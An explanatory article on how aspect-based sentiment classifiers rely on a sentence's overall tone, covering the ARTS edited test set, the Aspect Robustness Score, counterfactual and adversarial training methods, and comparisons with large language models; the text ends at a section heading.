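# Robustness of text classifiers to spurious context changes: synthetic counterfactual data and adversarial training

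## Why a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the classifier predicts the sentiment that a text expresses towards one thing named in it. For example, in the restaurant review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the correct label for the burgers is "positive" because "tasty" describes them. The word "crispy" is irrelevant to that label because it describes the fries.

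Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, used edits of this sentence to spell out what a sound classifier should and should not react to:

| Edit | Sentence | Correct answer for the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Positive |
| Reverse the opinion of the burgers | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | Negative |
| Reverse the opinion of the fries | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | Positive |
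| Add a complaint about something else | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | Positive |

A classifier that sums up the tone of the whole sentence gets the original right, but it has little basis for a decision on the edited versions, where praise and blame conflict. Researchers working on the robustness of text classifiers study how common such failures are, whether training on artificial sentences can fix them, and whether the fix holds on text that the creators of those sentences played no part in producing.

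### The task and its terms

Fei, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, treat the task as the classification of sentence-aspect pairs. The input is a sentence X, which is a sequence of n words, together with an aspect A, which is a run of words inside X. The output is a label y from the set C = {positive, neutral, negative}, and the classifier picks the label to which it gives the highest probability:

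ŷ = argmax over y in C of p(y | X, A)

A sentence that evaluates several aspects yields one item per aspect. In each item, the aspect whose sentiment is in question is the target aspect, and the others are non-target aspects. A sentence that evaluates both burgers and fries therefore appears in two items, once with the burgers as the target and once with the fries.

Many of the classifiers in this literature build on BERT, a language model that gained its general knowledge of English by filling in hidden words. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors of numbers for later layers to use. These vectors are called representations, and in the basic version of BERT each word's vector has 768 entries. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(y | X, A) over the training items, where y is the correct label. The loss is close to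 zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability falls.

An edit can change the correct label, as when "tasty" becomes "terrible", or preserve it, as when the fries go soggy or the service turns out poor. Fei and colleagues add a label-preserving edit that changes no opinion, rewriting "The food is fabulous, and anyway we enjoy the journey" as "The food tastes fabulous, and overall I enjoy the journey". A test needs both kinds of edit, because a program that always answered "positive" would pass every label-preserving edit of a positive sentence, and a program that flipped its answer at any change of wording would do well on label-changing edits.

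A counterfactual example is a copy of a sentence, edited as little as possible to change its correct label. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews and asked them to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The two versions then differ, as nearly as possible, only in the part that decides the label.

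### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

A spurious feature is a property of the text that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Kaushik and colleagues point out that standard statistical learning does not make this distinction, because training uses any reliable correlation that helps predict the label. They use causality to make it. Roughly, a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label.

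Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define this precisely in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not affect the classifier's output, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else were equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output is the same whichever value Z takes, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. In the burger example, Z could be the writer's opinion of the fries. The paper uses "counterfactual" in the broader, causal sense, which includes pairs whose label stays the same. Veitch and colleagues also describe how a spurious association gets into a dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent. Genre then predicts the score, although being a horror film does not make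 a film good.

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, whether a word is spurious depends on the target. If a sentence describes the fries as crispy and also mentions the burgers, "crispy" determines the label for the fries but is spurious for the burgers. No list of suspect words could therefore fix the problem.

The standard test data rarely penalise a classifier for confusing a sentence's overall tone with the sentiment toward one aspect. The data come from SemEval 2014, a research competition that supplied labelled reviews of laptops and restaurants. Xing and colleagues found that 50 of 63 papers on the task at leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 used them. In 83.9% of the laptop test items and 79.6% of the restaurant test items, all the aspects in the sentence share one sentiment, so overall tone is enough to find the answer in about four items out of five. Conflicting sentiments are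 also rare in the training data. *Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification* (2020) reports them in fewer than 10% of sentences in a restaurant training set that combines three years of SemEval, against nearly 100% in MAMS, a dataset whose annotators kept only sentences with at least two aspects of different sentiment. *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022) concludes that most SemEval sentences reduce the task to judging the sentence as a whole.

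A classifier that ignored the target aspect but correctly identified the tone whenever the aspects shared one would score at least 83.9% on the laptop test, higher than the 78.53% scored by the best of the nine models that Xing and colleagues examined. When the aspects agree, this classifier and one that attends to the target both give the correct label a high probability, so both have the same low cross-entropy loss. The loss can separate them only on the minority of items where the aspects disagree.

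Xing and colleagues built something close to that tone-reader, a version of BERT that receives the sentence without the aspect. It reached 73.04% on laptops and 80.62% on restaurants, while ordinary BERT, which does receive the aspect, reached 77.59% and 83.04%. Knowing what the question was about brought fewer than five points in one domain and fewer than three in the other. The blind version even outscored all five of the older, non-BERT models in the comparison, every one of which had some special machinery for handling aspects. (Part of that lead must be due to BERT's better grasp of English.)

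None of this proves that a particular classifier takes the shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) distinguish between a correlation in the data and a model's use of it. In their data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, one pattern of wording had ten times the normal odds of going with "contradiction". Yet when they edited the pattern out and compared predictions, they found that neither of the two models they trained relied on it. Their check on whole-review sentiment, run once and on BERT alone, found no exploited features among the 13 they could test. They had expected this because the features were sentiment words, which are what the task measures when the label covers the whole review. The result does not extend to aspect-level sentiment, where a sentiment word may describe something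 other than the aspect being classified.

The evidence for aspects is more direct. Xing and colleagues picked out the test items in which the target's sentiment differs from that of every other aspect. On these items, the best model's score fell from 78.53% to 59.32% for laptops and from 86.70% to 63.93% for restaurants. The groups are small, with 59 laptop items and 122 restaurant items, so a single laptop answer moves the score by 1.7 points. Sentences with mixed opinions may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Comparing a sentence with an edited near copy avoids much of this second problem, which is why they built ARTS, a larger test set of such edits.

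Other sentiment tasks show similar drops. Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older kind of model that reads text word by word, on film reviews. It reached 79.3% accuracy on original reviews and 55.7% on the counterfactual rewrites. BERT's accuracy fell less on the same reviews, but it fell by more than 30 points on natural language inference when people had rewritten one sentence of the pair. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reports drops of 10% to 37% on counterfactuals written by people. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) still reports a gap, with a model trained only on original data reaching 87.2% accuracy on the standard test and 62.8% on counterfactual pairs.

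Small trained classifiers of this sort also remain in practical use. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) describes models built for commercial work, including a 395-million-parameter encoder, that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this task by up to ten percentage points. Both general-purpose models date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how the commercial models rank against their successors.

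### Three meanings of "adversarial training"

Many of the proposed remedies go by the name of adversarial training, which covers at least three different procedures.

Xing and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean adding generated hard examples to the training data. They apply their edits to the training sentences, pool the results with the originals and train as before. "Data augmentation" is the clearer term, since only the examples change. But *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classes this as adversarial training, alongside methods that alter the loss function.

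One such method makes small worst-case shifts to word vectors. Text does not allow tiny changes, because there is nothing a hundredth of the way from "crispy" to "soggy". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore shift the embeddings, the vectors that stand for words on their way into the network. Write s for the embeddings of a text and g for the gradient of log p(y | s), which is the direction in which the correct label becomes more probable fastest. The harmful shift goes the opposite way:

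r = −ε g / ‖g‖

Here ε sets the step size. Training then adds −log p(y | s + r) to the loss to train the network to give the correct label even after the shift. Random noise of similar size helps less because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. On film reviews, a variant that also learns from unlabelled text cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

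Miyato and colleagues present the method only as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They say it is no defence against an adversary, because a shifted vector corresponds to no word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embeddings. In *Adversarial Training for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with BERT*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2020) applied it to judging sentiment towards one aspect of a review, such as the burgers or the fries. Accuracy rose by 0.46 points on laptops and 0.11 on restaurants over their best BERT model without it. They measured these gains on the ordinary test sets, where tone is enough to get most answers right. The method also keeps the label fixed when it shifts the vectors, so it provides no examples of edits that should change the answer.

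The remaining procedure, adversarial training, trains two parts of a network against each other. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) considers a classifier that has labelled film reviews but only unlabelled book reviews. A label predictor learns sentiment from the film reviews, while a discriminator uses the same internal representation to learn to tell film reviews from book reviews. The encoder that produces this representation is trained to help the label predictor and make the discriminator fail. A "gradient reversal layer" does this by passing the representation forward unchanged and multiplying the discriminator's training signal by a negative number on the way back. If training succeeds, the representation keeps what predicts sentiment and loses what identifies the source. Fei and colleagues use a similar method, but their discriminator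 guesses the type of synthetic edit instead of the domain.

### Familiar edits and unfamiliar text

Any of these procedures can raise a classifier's score. A higher score may mean that the classifier has become better at handling the kind of edits it trained on, or better on data from elsewhere. The first improvement is easier to achieve and does not guarantee the second.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network only on rewritten film reviews, and it scored 89.1% on other rewritten reviews but 62.5% on the originals. The rewrites evidently had regularities of their own, which the network learned just as a network trained on the originals had learned theirs. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. Both kinds of text were in the training data, so these results don't show how well the network would do on a third kind.

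Fei and colleagues separate "in-house" tests, drawn from the same source as the training data, from "out-of-house" tests, which include ARTS and MAMS. These two differ in how closely they resemble the training data. ARTS consists of edited SemEval sentences, and the synthetic training data of Fei and colleagues contain edits much like the ones used to make it. The MAMS sentences were not produced by such edits, but according to Xing and colleagues they come from the same pool of restaurant reviews as the SemEval sentences. A stricter out-of-distribution test would use another source or domain.

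Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor in the training domain is also the best invariant predictor in a new domain. The two domains must share the same causal structure and label proportions, and may differ only in how the spurious feature is associated with the label. The result applies, for example, to text whose label causes its wording, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review. A move from one set of restaurant reviews to another with more mixed opinions might nearly meet these conditions. A move from restaurants to laptops probably would not, because the vocabulary of praise changes too. For example, "light" is usually praise for a laptop but may be a complaint about a portion of food.

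## How sensitivity to context edits is measured

ARTS, the Aspect Robustness Test Set, is a collection of test sentences edited in the same ways as the burger example. Xing and colleagues started from the SemEval 2014 test data, removed items with conflicting labels, and kept 638 laptop items and 1,120 restaurant items. They wrote a program that edits these items in three ways, then had people check and repair the output.

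### Three automatic edits

To reverse the opinion of the target aspect, the program needs labels showing which words express it. An earlier annotation project had marked these words for 466 of the laptop items and 846 of the restaurant items, so the program could reverse only those. It looks up antonyms of each opinion word in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Many words have several senses, and a plain lookup often returns the opposite of the wrong one, so the program keeps only antonyms with the same part of speech as the original word. If several remain, it favours words already in the dataset's vocabulary and picks one at random. For example, "It's light and easy to transport" becomes "It's heavy and difficult to transport".

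Some opinion words have no suitable antonym, and many opinions are longer phrases. In these cases, the program puts "not" before the opinion word if it is an adjective or verb, and otherwise negates the nearest verb. For example, "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally". Finally, the program repairs conjunctions, using a word such as "and" if the opinions on either side now agree, or "but" if they disagree. Without this step, it would produce sentences like "The food is good, and the decor is nasty".

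The second edit changes only the opinions about non-target aspects. The program uses the same method to reverse each non-target opinion that agrees with the target's. Where a non-target opinion already disagrees, it adds an adverb such as "extremely" to strengthen the disagreement. In "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor", with the food as the target, the price becomes unreasonable and the service extremely poor, while the correct answer for the food stays positive. This edit needs at least one non-target aspect with an opinion of its own. Of the 846 restaurant items with marked opinion words, 263 are excluded because they have only one aspect, and another 132 because the target shares its opinion words with a non-target aspect. After a few further exclusions, 444 restaurant items and 135 laptop items remain.

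The third edit adds new aspects at the end of the sentence. Xing and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to collect short evaluations from the dataset, such as "service is severely slow" and "desserts are out of this world". For each test item, they randomly draw one to three evaluations that cover aspects the sentence does not mention and whose sentiment differs from the target's. For example, they add complaints about the management, the music and the service to a sentence praising the food and the beer. This edit works on every item.

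| Version | Laptop items | Restaurant items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 638 | 1,120 |
| Target opinion reversed | 466 | 846 |
| Non-target opinions reversed or exaggerated | 135 | 444 |
| Opposite-sentiment aspects added | 638 | 1,120 |
| Total | 1,877 | 3,530 |

The edits make overall tone a much less reliable guide to the sentiment towards the target aspect. The share of items in which every non-target aspect differs in sentiment from the target rises from 9% to 38% for laptops and from 11% to 42% for restaurants. The edits also reduce the ratio of positive to negative items in the restaurant test from 3.71 in the original to 1.77 in ARTS. A classifier that leans towards "positive" therefore loses some accuracy on ARTS because of this change alone.

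None of the edits in ARTS reword the background while leaving every opinion unchanged. Fei and colleagues built a separate restaurant test of such edits, which they generated automatically and then inspected by hand. BERT scored 81.36% on it, compared with 83.04% on the ordinary restaurant test, so rewording the background alone seems to do little harm to BERT's performance.

### What the human judges found

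Two native speakers judged whether each sentence was fluent and whether each aspect had the intended sentiment. They accepted 92.27% of the laptop items and 92.35% of the restaurant items as fluent, and 93.93% and 95.24%, respectively, as correct in sentiment. They agreed on 91% to 96% of the items, depending on the domain and the question. Annotators then repaired the rejected sentences with small changes, so the released test set is cleaner than the version the two speakers judged.

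The program's raw output was probably somewhat worse than the acceptance rates suggest, because the rates also count unedited original sentences. The accepted and repaired items add up to 1,877 for laptops and 3,530 for restaurants, which are the totals with the originals included. If all the originals passed the fluency check, about 88% of the generated sentences were accepted for laptops and 89% for restaurants.

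The most common error was a wrong antonym, in about 2% of cases. For example, the weight of a laptop changed from "light" to "dark", an adjective with the wrong meaning. Ungrammatical negations accounted for about another 1.1%. The program also cannot reverse an opinion that depends on common sense, such as "a 2-hour wait", which is a complaint but contains no opinion word to flip. ARTS therefore tests reversals mainly on opinions that the reviewer stated outright.

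### The Aspect Robustness Score

Xing and colleagues score a model on groups of sentences. A group consists of an original item and all its edited versions, and it counts as correct only if the model gets every member right. Let N be the number of original items and Vᵢ the set of versions of item i, including the original. The Aspect Robustness Score (ARS) is then

ARS = (1/N) Σᵢ Πᵥ∈Vᵢ 1[ŷ(v) = y(v)]

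The bracket equals 1 if the predicted label ŷ(v) matches the correct label y(v) and 0 otherwise, so one wrong prediction makes the whole product zero.

This is a strict standard. If an item has all four versions and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of getting all four right. Without independence, its ARS could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever fell on the same item, to 90%, if the errors always fell on the same items.

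Only 21% of the laptop items and 40% of the restaurant items in ARTS have four versions, because many sentences do not qualify for the reversals. With the actual mix of versions, a model that is 90% accurate and makes independent errors would have an ARS of about 73% for laptops and 72% for restaurants.

ARS can therefore be lower than ordinary accuracy even if the edits do not make a model less accurate. BERT's accuracy on the original restaurant items is 83.04%, and its ARS is 54.82%. A model with 83.04% accuracy on every version of the items and independent errors would have an ARS of about 56%. Errors on near copies of a sentence tend to coincide, so a real model with that accuracy would probably have a higher ARS. Still, the accuracy on each type of edit is better evidence of what went wrong than the total drop from ordinary accuracy to ARS.

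Many later papers report plain accuracy on ARTS, which counts each of the 3,530 restaurant sentences separately and is not comparable with ARS. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DINER*, report both measures for a BERT model they retrained. Its accuracy was about 21 points higher than its ARS on both restaurants (78.56% against 57.86%) and laptops (70.43% against 49.53%).

Some published numbers fit neither measure. Fei and colleagues report what they call an accuracy of 66.23% for BERT on ARTS restaurants, while Xing and colleagues report an ARS of 54.82%. Both papers give the same BERT scores for each type of edit, but pooling those scores with the accuracy on the originals gives about 77%. The 66.23% figure can safely be compared with other figures in the same paper, but with few from elsewhere.

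### Nine models from 2016 to 2019

Xing and colleagues tested nine models, all trained on the original SemEval data. Five are older networks without BERT: MemNet, GatedCNN, AttLSTM, TD-LSTM and GCN. BERT-PT is BERT with further training on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and CapsBERT adds a more elaborate classification network on top of BERT. BERT-Sent is the version of BERT that receives the sentence without the aspect. The table gives their results on the restaurant data as percentages. The last three columns show accuracy on the edited sentences.

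| Model | Original accuracy | ARS | Target reversed | Non-targets reversed | Aspects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 75.18 | 21.52 | 27.54 | 73.65 | 60.71 |
| GatedCNN | 76.96 | 13.12 | 23.17 | 72.97 | 54.91 |
| AttLSTM | 75.98 | 14.64 | 28.96 | 61.26 | 52.32 |
| TD-LSTM | 78.12 | 30.18 | 34.99 | 75.68 | 70.18 |
| GCN | 77.86 | 24.73 | 35.58 | 79.50 | 65.00 |
| BERT-Sent | 80.62 | 10.89 | 44.80 | 57.21 | 30.89 |
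| CapsBERT | 83.48 | 55.36 | 71.87 | 74.55 | 77.86 |
| BERT | 83.04 | 54.82 | 63.00 | 83.33 | 79.20 |
| BERT-PT | 86.70 | 59.29 | 72.81 | 81.76 | 80.27 |

Reversing the target's opinion lowered accuracy the most. On the restaurant items that allow this edit, average accuracy fell from 86.92% to 44.75%. Changing the non-target opinions lowered it from 88.96% to 73.32%, and adding new aspects lowered it from 79.77% to 63.48%. The laptop results follow the same order, with drops of 34 points for reversed targets and 17 to 18 points for the other two edits.

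Confusion between aspects cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy on reversed targets. In 224 of the 466 laptop items with a reversed target, the sentence has only one aspect, so no opinion about another aspect can mislead the model. The best of the five older networks got 35.62% of the 466 items right and 300 wrong. Only 242 items have more than one aspect, so at least 58 of its errors were on single-aspect sentences, where it only had to detect that "good" had changed to "bad" or that a "not" had been added. Low scores on this edit therefore combine two faults, attending to the wrong aspect and failing to register the new wording.

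The name of the aspect may also contribute. Wu and colleagues report that more than half of the targets in the SemEval data occur with only one label. They trained a model on the aspect without the review, and it performed similarly on the original and edited sentences except where the edit reversed the opinion about the target. A classifier that has learned to associate an aspect's name with praise may answer "positive" whatever the review says about it, and only an edit that changes the label can reveal this.

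When Xing and colleagues reversed the non-target opinions and also added new aspects, average accuracy fell by about 32 points in both domains, roughly the sum of the drops from each edit alone. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.44% to 76.58% on the restaurant items.

### The baseline without the aspect

BERT-Sent gives the same answer for every aspect in a sentence. It still got most of the ordinary restaurant test right, but its ARS was only 10.89%. Most of its failures come from the added aspects. Adding several complaints to a sentence of praise stops its overall tone from being positive, and BERT-Sent got only 30.89% of the versions with added aspects right. Every item has such a version, so its ARS could not have exceeded 30.89%.

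It did better than the older networks on reversed targets, scoring 59.44% on laptops and 44.80% on restaurants. Single-aspect sentences probably explain this, since reversing the only opinion in a sentence also reverses the sentence's tone. They make up 48% of the reversed-target items for laptops and 31% for restaurants.

The paper's best-known number, the accuracy drop of up to 69.73% reported in its abstract, also comes from this baseline. The model cannot tell the aspects apart, and its accuracy fell by 69.73 percentage points, from 80.62% to 10.89%. Among the models that receive the aspect, GatedCNN had the largest fall on restaurants, at 63.84 points, while BERT fell by 28.22. When Xing and colleagues combined the two edits of non-target aspects, BERT was right on 76.58% of the restaurant items and BERT-Sent on 11.94%, which shows that BERT makes some use of the aspect.

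Plain accuracy hides much of this difference. The baseline is right about 53% of the time on the pooled original and edited restaurant sentences, even though it ignores the aspect it is asked about. *Aspect-specific Context Modeling for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same figure, 53.86%, for its own BERT model without aspect information. Plain accuracy on ARTS restaurants is therefore best judged by how far it exceeds this baseline.

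### Which designs held up

Pretraining on large amounts of text made the greatest difference. BERT's ARS on laptops was 50.94%, while none of the five older networks exceeded 22.57%. Further training on reviews raised the score to 53.29% for BERT-PT. CapsBERT scored 55.36% on restaurants but only 25.86% on laptops, a drop that Xing and colleagues attribute to a component its developers designed by hand for restaurant reviews.

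Among the older networks, TD-LSTM and GCN were the most robust in both domains, and both use the aspect's position in the sentence. TD-LSTM reads the words before and after the aspect separately. The other three networks use attention, which weights words by their estimated relevance to the aspect, or attach a vector for the aspect to each word. Their laptop ARS was between 9.87% and 16.93%. We can't conclude from these five models that position is the cause, because they differ in many other ways, but later experiments also suggest that it is.

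Ma and colleagues changed only how the classifier uses BERT's output. Their model without aspect information classifies from a single vector for the whole sentence, and its accuracy on ARTS restaurants was 53.86%. Averaging the vectors for the aspect's first and last word-pieces instead raised accuracy to 77.36%. These vectors already contain information about the surrounding words, so the classifier needs little else to find the relevant opinion. Placing special markers around the aspect raised accuracy further, to 78.10%. The version with markers reached 80.88% when it used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. All of these models trained only on original SemEval sentences.

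In one comparison, Fei and colleagues tested BERT combined with a network that passes information along the grammatical links between words, for instance from "tasty" to "burgers". The combined model scored 73.48% on ARTS restaurants, compared with 66.23% for BERT alone. The grammatical information seems to help, since accuracy fell steeply when they supplied syntax-based models with analyses from progressively worse parsers.

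The nine-model results are by now history, since the youngest of these systems dates from 2019. Without edited training data, however, ARS has improved less than one might expect. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the highest scores are 59.40% for laptops, from their own RoBERTa-based method, and 64.55% for restaurants, from a method published in 2022. BERT-PT had reached 53.29% and 59.29%. (Training on generated edits raises the scores much further, but then the model has practised on the kind of sentence that makes up the test.)

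### MAMS and naturally mixed opinions

A test set edited by a program contains artifacts of that program. In ARTS, the added complaints always come at the end of the sentence, and the reversals tend to involve words with convenient antonyms. The human-annotated MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment), from 2019, avoids these artifacts because every sentence contains conflicting opinions written by the reviewers themselves. Its test set has 1,336 items.

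A model that judges only a sentence's overall tone therefore cannot be right about every aspect in it. When Xing and colleagues trained and tested their models on MAMS, BERT-Sent reached only 49.25%, some 31 points below its score on the SemEval restaurant data, while BERT reached 84.51%, slightly above its SemEval score. Natural sentences selected for mixed opinions can thus distinguish models that use the aspect from models that ignore it.

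BERT's good result depends on its training data. Fei and colleagues trained BERT on the SemEval restaurant data and tested it on MAMS, where it scored 51.32%, barely above the 49.25% of the model that trained on MAMS without receiving the aspect. Part of the loss may come from the two teams of annotators applying the labels differently. The rest fits the shortcut explanation, since the SemEval training data contain few mixed sentences.

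Training on MAMS instead of SemEval data also helped on the edited sentences. All nine models that Xing and colleagues tested had a higher ARS on ARTS restaurants, with BERT's rising from 54.82% to 62.77%. MAMS contains no generated edits, so this gain cannot come from familiarity with the editing program. The gain was limited, though, and the BERT model trained on MAMS had an ARS of only 61.38% when they applied their three edits to the MAMS test sentences.

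MAMS cannot be used to identify what misled a model, because it does not pair each sentence with a version in which one opinion is changed. ARTS has such pairs, but its text is less natural. ARTS also combines sensitivity (changing the answer when it should change) and stability (keeping the answer when it should not change) in one score, while measures from 2026 report them separately.

### Large language models on the same edits

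A large language model can do the task from a written instruction, without any training on SemEval. The instruction may include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). Published evidence is mixed on whether the lack of SemEval training makes such a model less prone to shortcuts in the SemEval labels, and most of it concerns models that are now several generations old.

*TextFlint* (2021) describes a toolkit that automates the three ARTS edits, among many others. It yields 847 restaurant sentences in which the opinion about the target is reversed, 582 in which opinions about non-targets are reversed, and 847 with added aspects. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) used the toolkit to compare prompted OpenAI models with classifiers trained on the task. Given three solved examples, text-davinci-003, the newest of the OpenAI models, scored about 93% on the original restaurant items.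 Its accuracy was 89.47% with added aspects, 70.95% with reversed non-targets and 70.68% with a reversed target. It was more accurate than all four BERT-based classifiers in the comparison on every edit, but still lost more than 20 points when existing opinions were reversed.

Without solved examples, the same model did far worse, scoring 47.93% to 55.25% on the edited restaurant sentences. Its score also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 20 points for added aspects. A single score for a prompted model may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

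These figures do not carry over to ARTS. BERT scored 53.09% on the toolkit's sentences with reversed non-targets and 83.33% on the corresponding part of ARTS. The two BERT models were trained differently, but the 30-point gap suggests that the sentences also differ considerably.

Which of two models counts as more robust can depend on the measure. Wu and colleagues tested the large language model GPT-3.5-turbo on ARTS, where its ARS was 46.39% on laptops and 45.01% on restaurants, below their retrained BERT in both domains. (The paper's text gives GPT-3.5-turbo 50.94% and 54.82%, but its results table lists those as BERT's scores.) On restaurants, however, GPT-3.5-turbo had the higher plain accuracy, 79.21% against 78.56% for BERT. It made slightly fewer errors there, but they were spread over many more groups of sentences.

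In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on sentences edited with the toolkit. With few-shot prompting, accuracy was 75.71% on original items and 70.30% on edited ones. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the first figure to 77.27% but lowered the second to 68.60%, widening the gap. Their method samples many lines of reasoning, groups similar ones, and picks a typical one from each group. It then shows the model training examples of similar faulty reasoning with corrections, and takes a weighted vote over the improved answers. This reached 79.78% on original items and 78.69% on edited ones, nearly closing the gap. But the paper pools all three edits into one figure, so good results on added aspects could hide a weakness on reversed targets.

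Published results from 2025 and 2026 on ARTS, MAMS sentiment or similar edits are hard to find. Recent work tends to use the ordinary tests instead. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) compares ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the standard SemEval reviews as its aspect-level data. Liskowski and Jankowski report 83.36% on SemEval laptops for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86.05% for an eight-billion-parameter model they trained for the task. A model can classify most items on that test correctly from overall tone alone, so scores in this range do not show whether it distinguishes the sentiment toward each aspect.

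## Building synthetic sentences by rule: flipped opinions, rewritten backgrounds, added aspects

Training on MAMS makes classifiers more robust, but people had to label every sentence in it. Fei and colleagues wanted a similar benefit without the manual labeling, so they wrote a program that makes three sets of edited copies of the SemEval training sentences. The program changes the opinion about the target aspect in the first set, rewrites the words around that opinion in the second, and adds evaluations of other aspects in the third.

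The first and third sets resemble the edits in ARTS, but ARTS relied on human labels for the opinion words and on people to repair the output. Fei and colleagues use neither, because they wanted a fully automatic method and thought it unfair to compare a classifier that had benefited from extra human labels with classifiers that had not. Instead of human checks, their program scores each edit and discards those below a threshold.

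### Changing the opinion about the target

The program first has to find the words that express the opinion. It runs a parser that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and it looks for four kinds of link:

| Link between aspect and opinion | Example | Aspect | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective attached to the aspect | a reasonable price | price | reasonable |
| Aspect as subject | the room is small | room | small |
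| Aspect as direct object | I love the smell | smell | love |
| Opinion completing the verb | The beer tastes spicy | beer | spicy |

The parser gets both the link and its type right for 93.4% of words on its own test data. It was trained on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly edited news prose, so it probably makes more mistakes on reviews.

Next, the program looks up the opinion word in a sentiment lexicon such as SentiWordNet, which attaches sentiment scores to WordNet entries. For "difficult", it finds the antonyms "easy" and "simple" and the synonyms "hard" and "tough". Substituting an antonym changes the sentence's label, while substituting a synonym preserves it, so only the antonym sentences are counterfactual examples. A flip can lead to either of the other two labels, so a positive sentence may become neutral or negative.

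Some opinions have no usable replacement, especially neutral ones and those found through the last two links in the table. For these, the program inserts "not", so that "I will try this restaurant next time" becomes "I will not try this restaurant next time". If it finds several opinion expressions about one aspect, it can change them all together.

### The score for a flip

Let a(w, c) be the lexicon's score, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the word w expresses the sentiment c. The program replaces the old word s, which has the label c_s, with the new word t, which should have the label c_t. The score for this edit is

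p_a = a(s, c_s) × 2a(t, c_t) / Σ a(t, c), with the sum over the two labels c other than c_t

The first factor is high if the old word strongly expresses the original label, which Fei and colleagues take as a sign that the program has found the right word. The second factor is the new word's score for the intended label, divided by the average of its scores for the other two. The program discards an edit if p_a is below 0.2.

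SentiWordNet gives each entry a positive, a negative and an objective score, which add up to 1. *Comparing and Combining Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2014) gives the entry for "bad, wicked, terrible" as an example, with a negative score of 0.85, an objective score of 0.15 and a positive score of 0. Suppose that the lexicon gives "tasty" a positive score of 0.5 (an assumed value), and that the program turns "tasty burgers" into "terrible burgers". Counting "objective" as neutral, the score is

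p_a = 0.5 × (2 × 0.85) / (0.15 + 0) ≈ 5.67

The edit passes easily. For a rejected edit, suppose that the program tries to turn "awful beer" into "cold beer" with a positive label, and that "awful" has a negative score of 0.5 (also assumed). *Assessing Sentiment Strength in Words Prior Polarities* (2012) lists SentiWordNet's scores for five senses of "cold". The fourth has a positive score of 0.125 and a negative score of 0.375, which leaves 0.5 for objective. The result is

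p_a = 0.5 × (2 × 0.125) / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 0.14

This is below 0.2, so the program discards the sentence.

Fei and colleagues define p_a as the likelihood of a successful edit, but a score of 5.67 cannot be a probability. The formula is a ratio with no upper limit, and it is undefined when the new word scores 1 for the intended label, because the denominator is zero. A threshold of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance of success, and it is easy to meet. If the old word scores 0.5, the new word passes with a score of only 0.17 for the intended label, even if the lexicon assigns the remaining 0.83 to the other two labels.

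The result also depends on which sense of the word the program looks up. The fifth sense of "cold" has a positive score of 0.625, so the rejected edit would pass with a p_a of 1.67. The first two senses have a positive score of 0, which makes p_a 0 as well. The formula uses one score per word, but the lexicon scores each sense separately, and Fei and colleagues don't explain how they choose. Because a program generated the scores, some are wrong, as *The User Feedback on SentiWordNet* (2013) acknowledges. The scores are also meant for general use, so they don't reflect what a word implies about a laptop or a meal.

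Fei and colleagues also write that they always keep replacements with the same part of speech as the original word. They may mean only that a replacement must have the same part of speech, as in ARTS. A literal reading would exempt most antonyms from the threshold, but the exemption cannot be that broad, because they found that raising the threshold sharply reduced the number of sentences.

### Where flips go wrong

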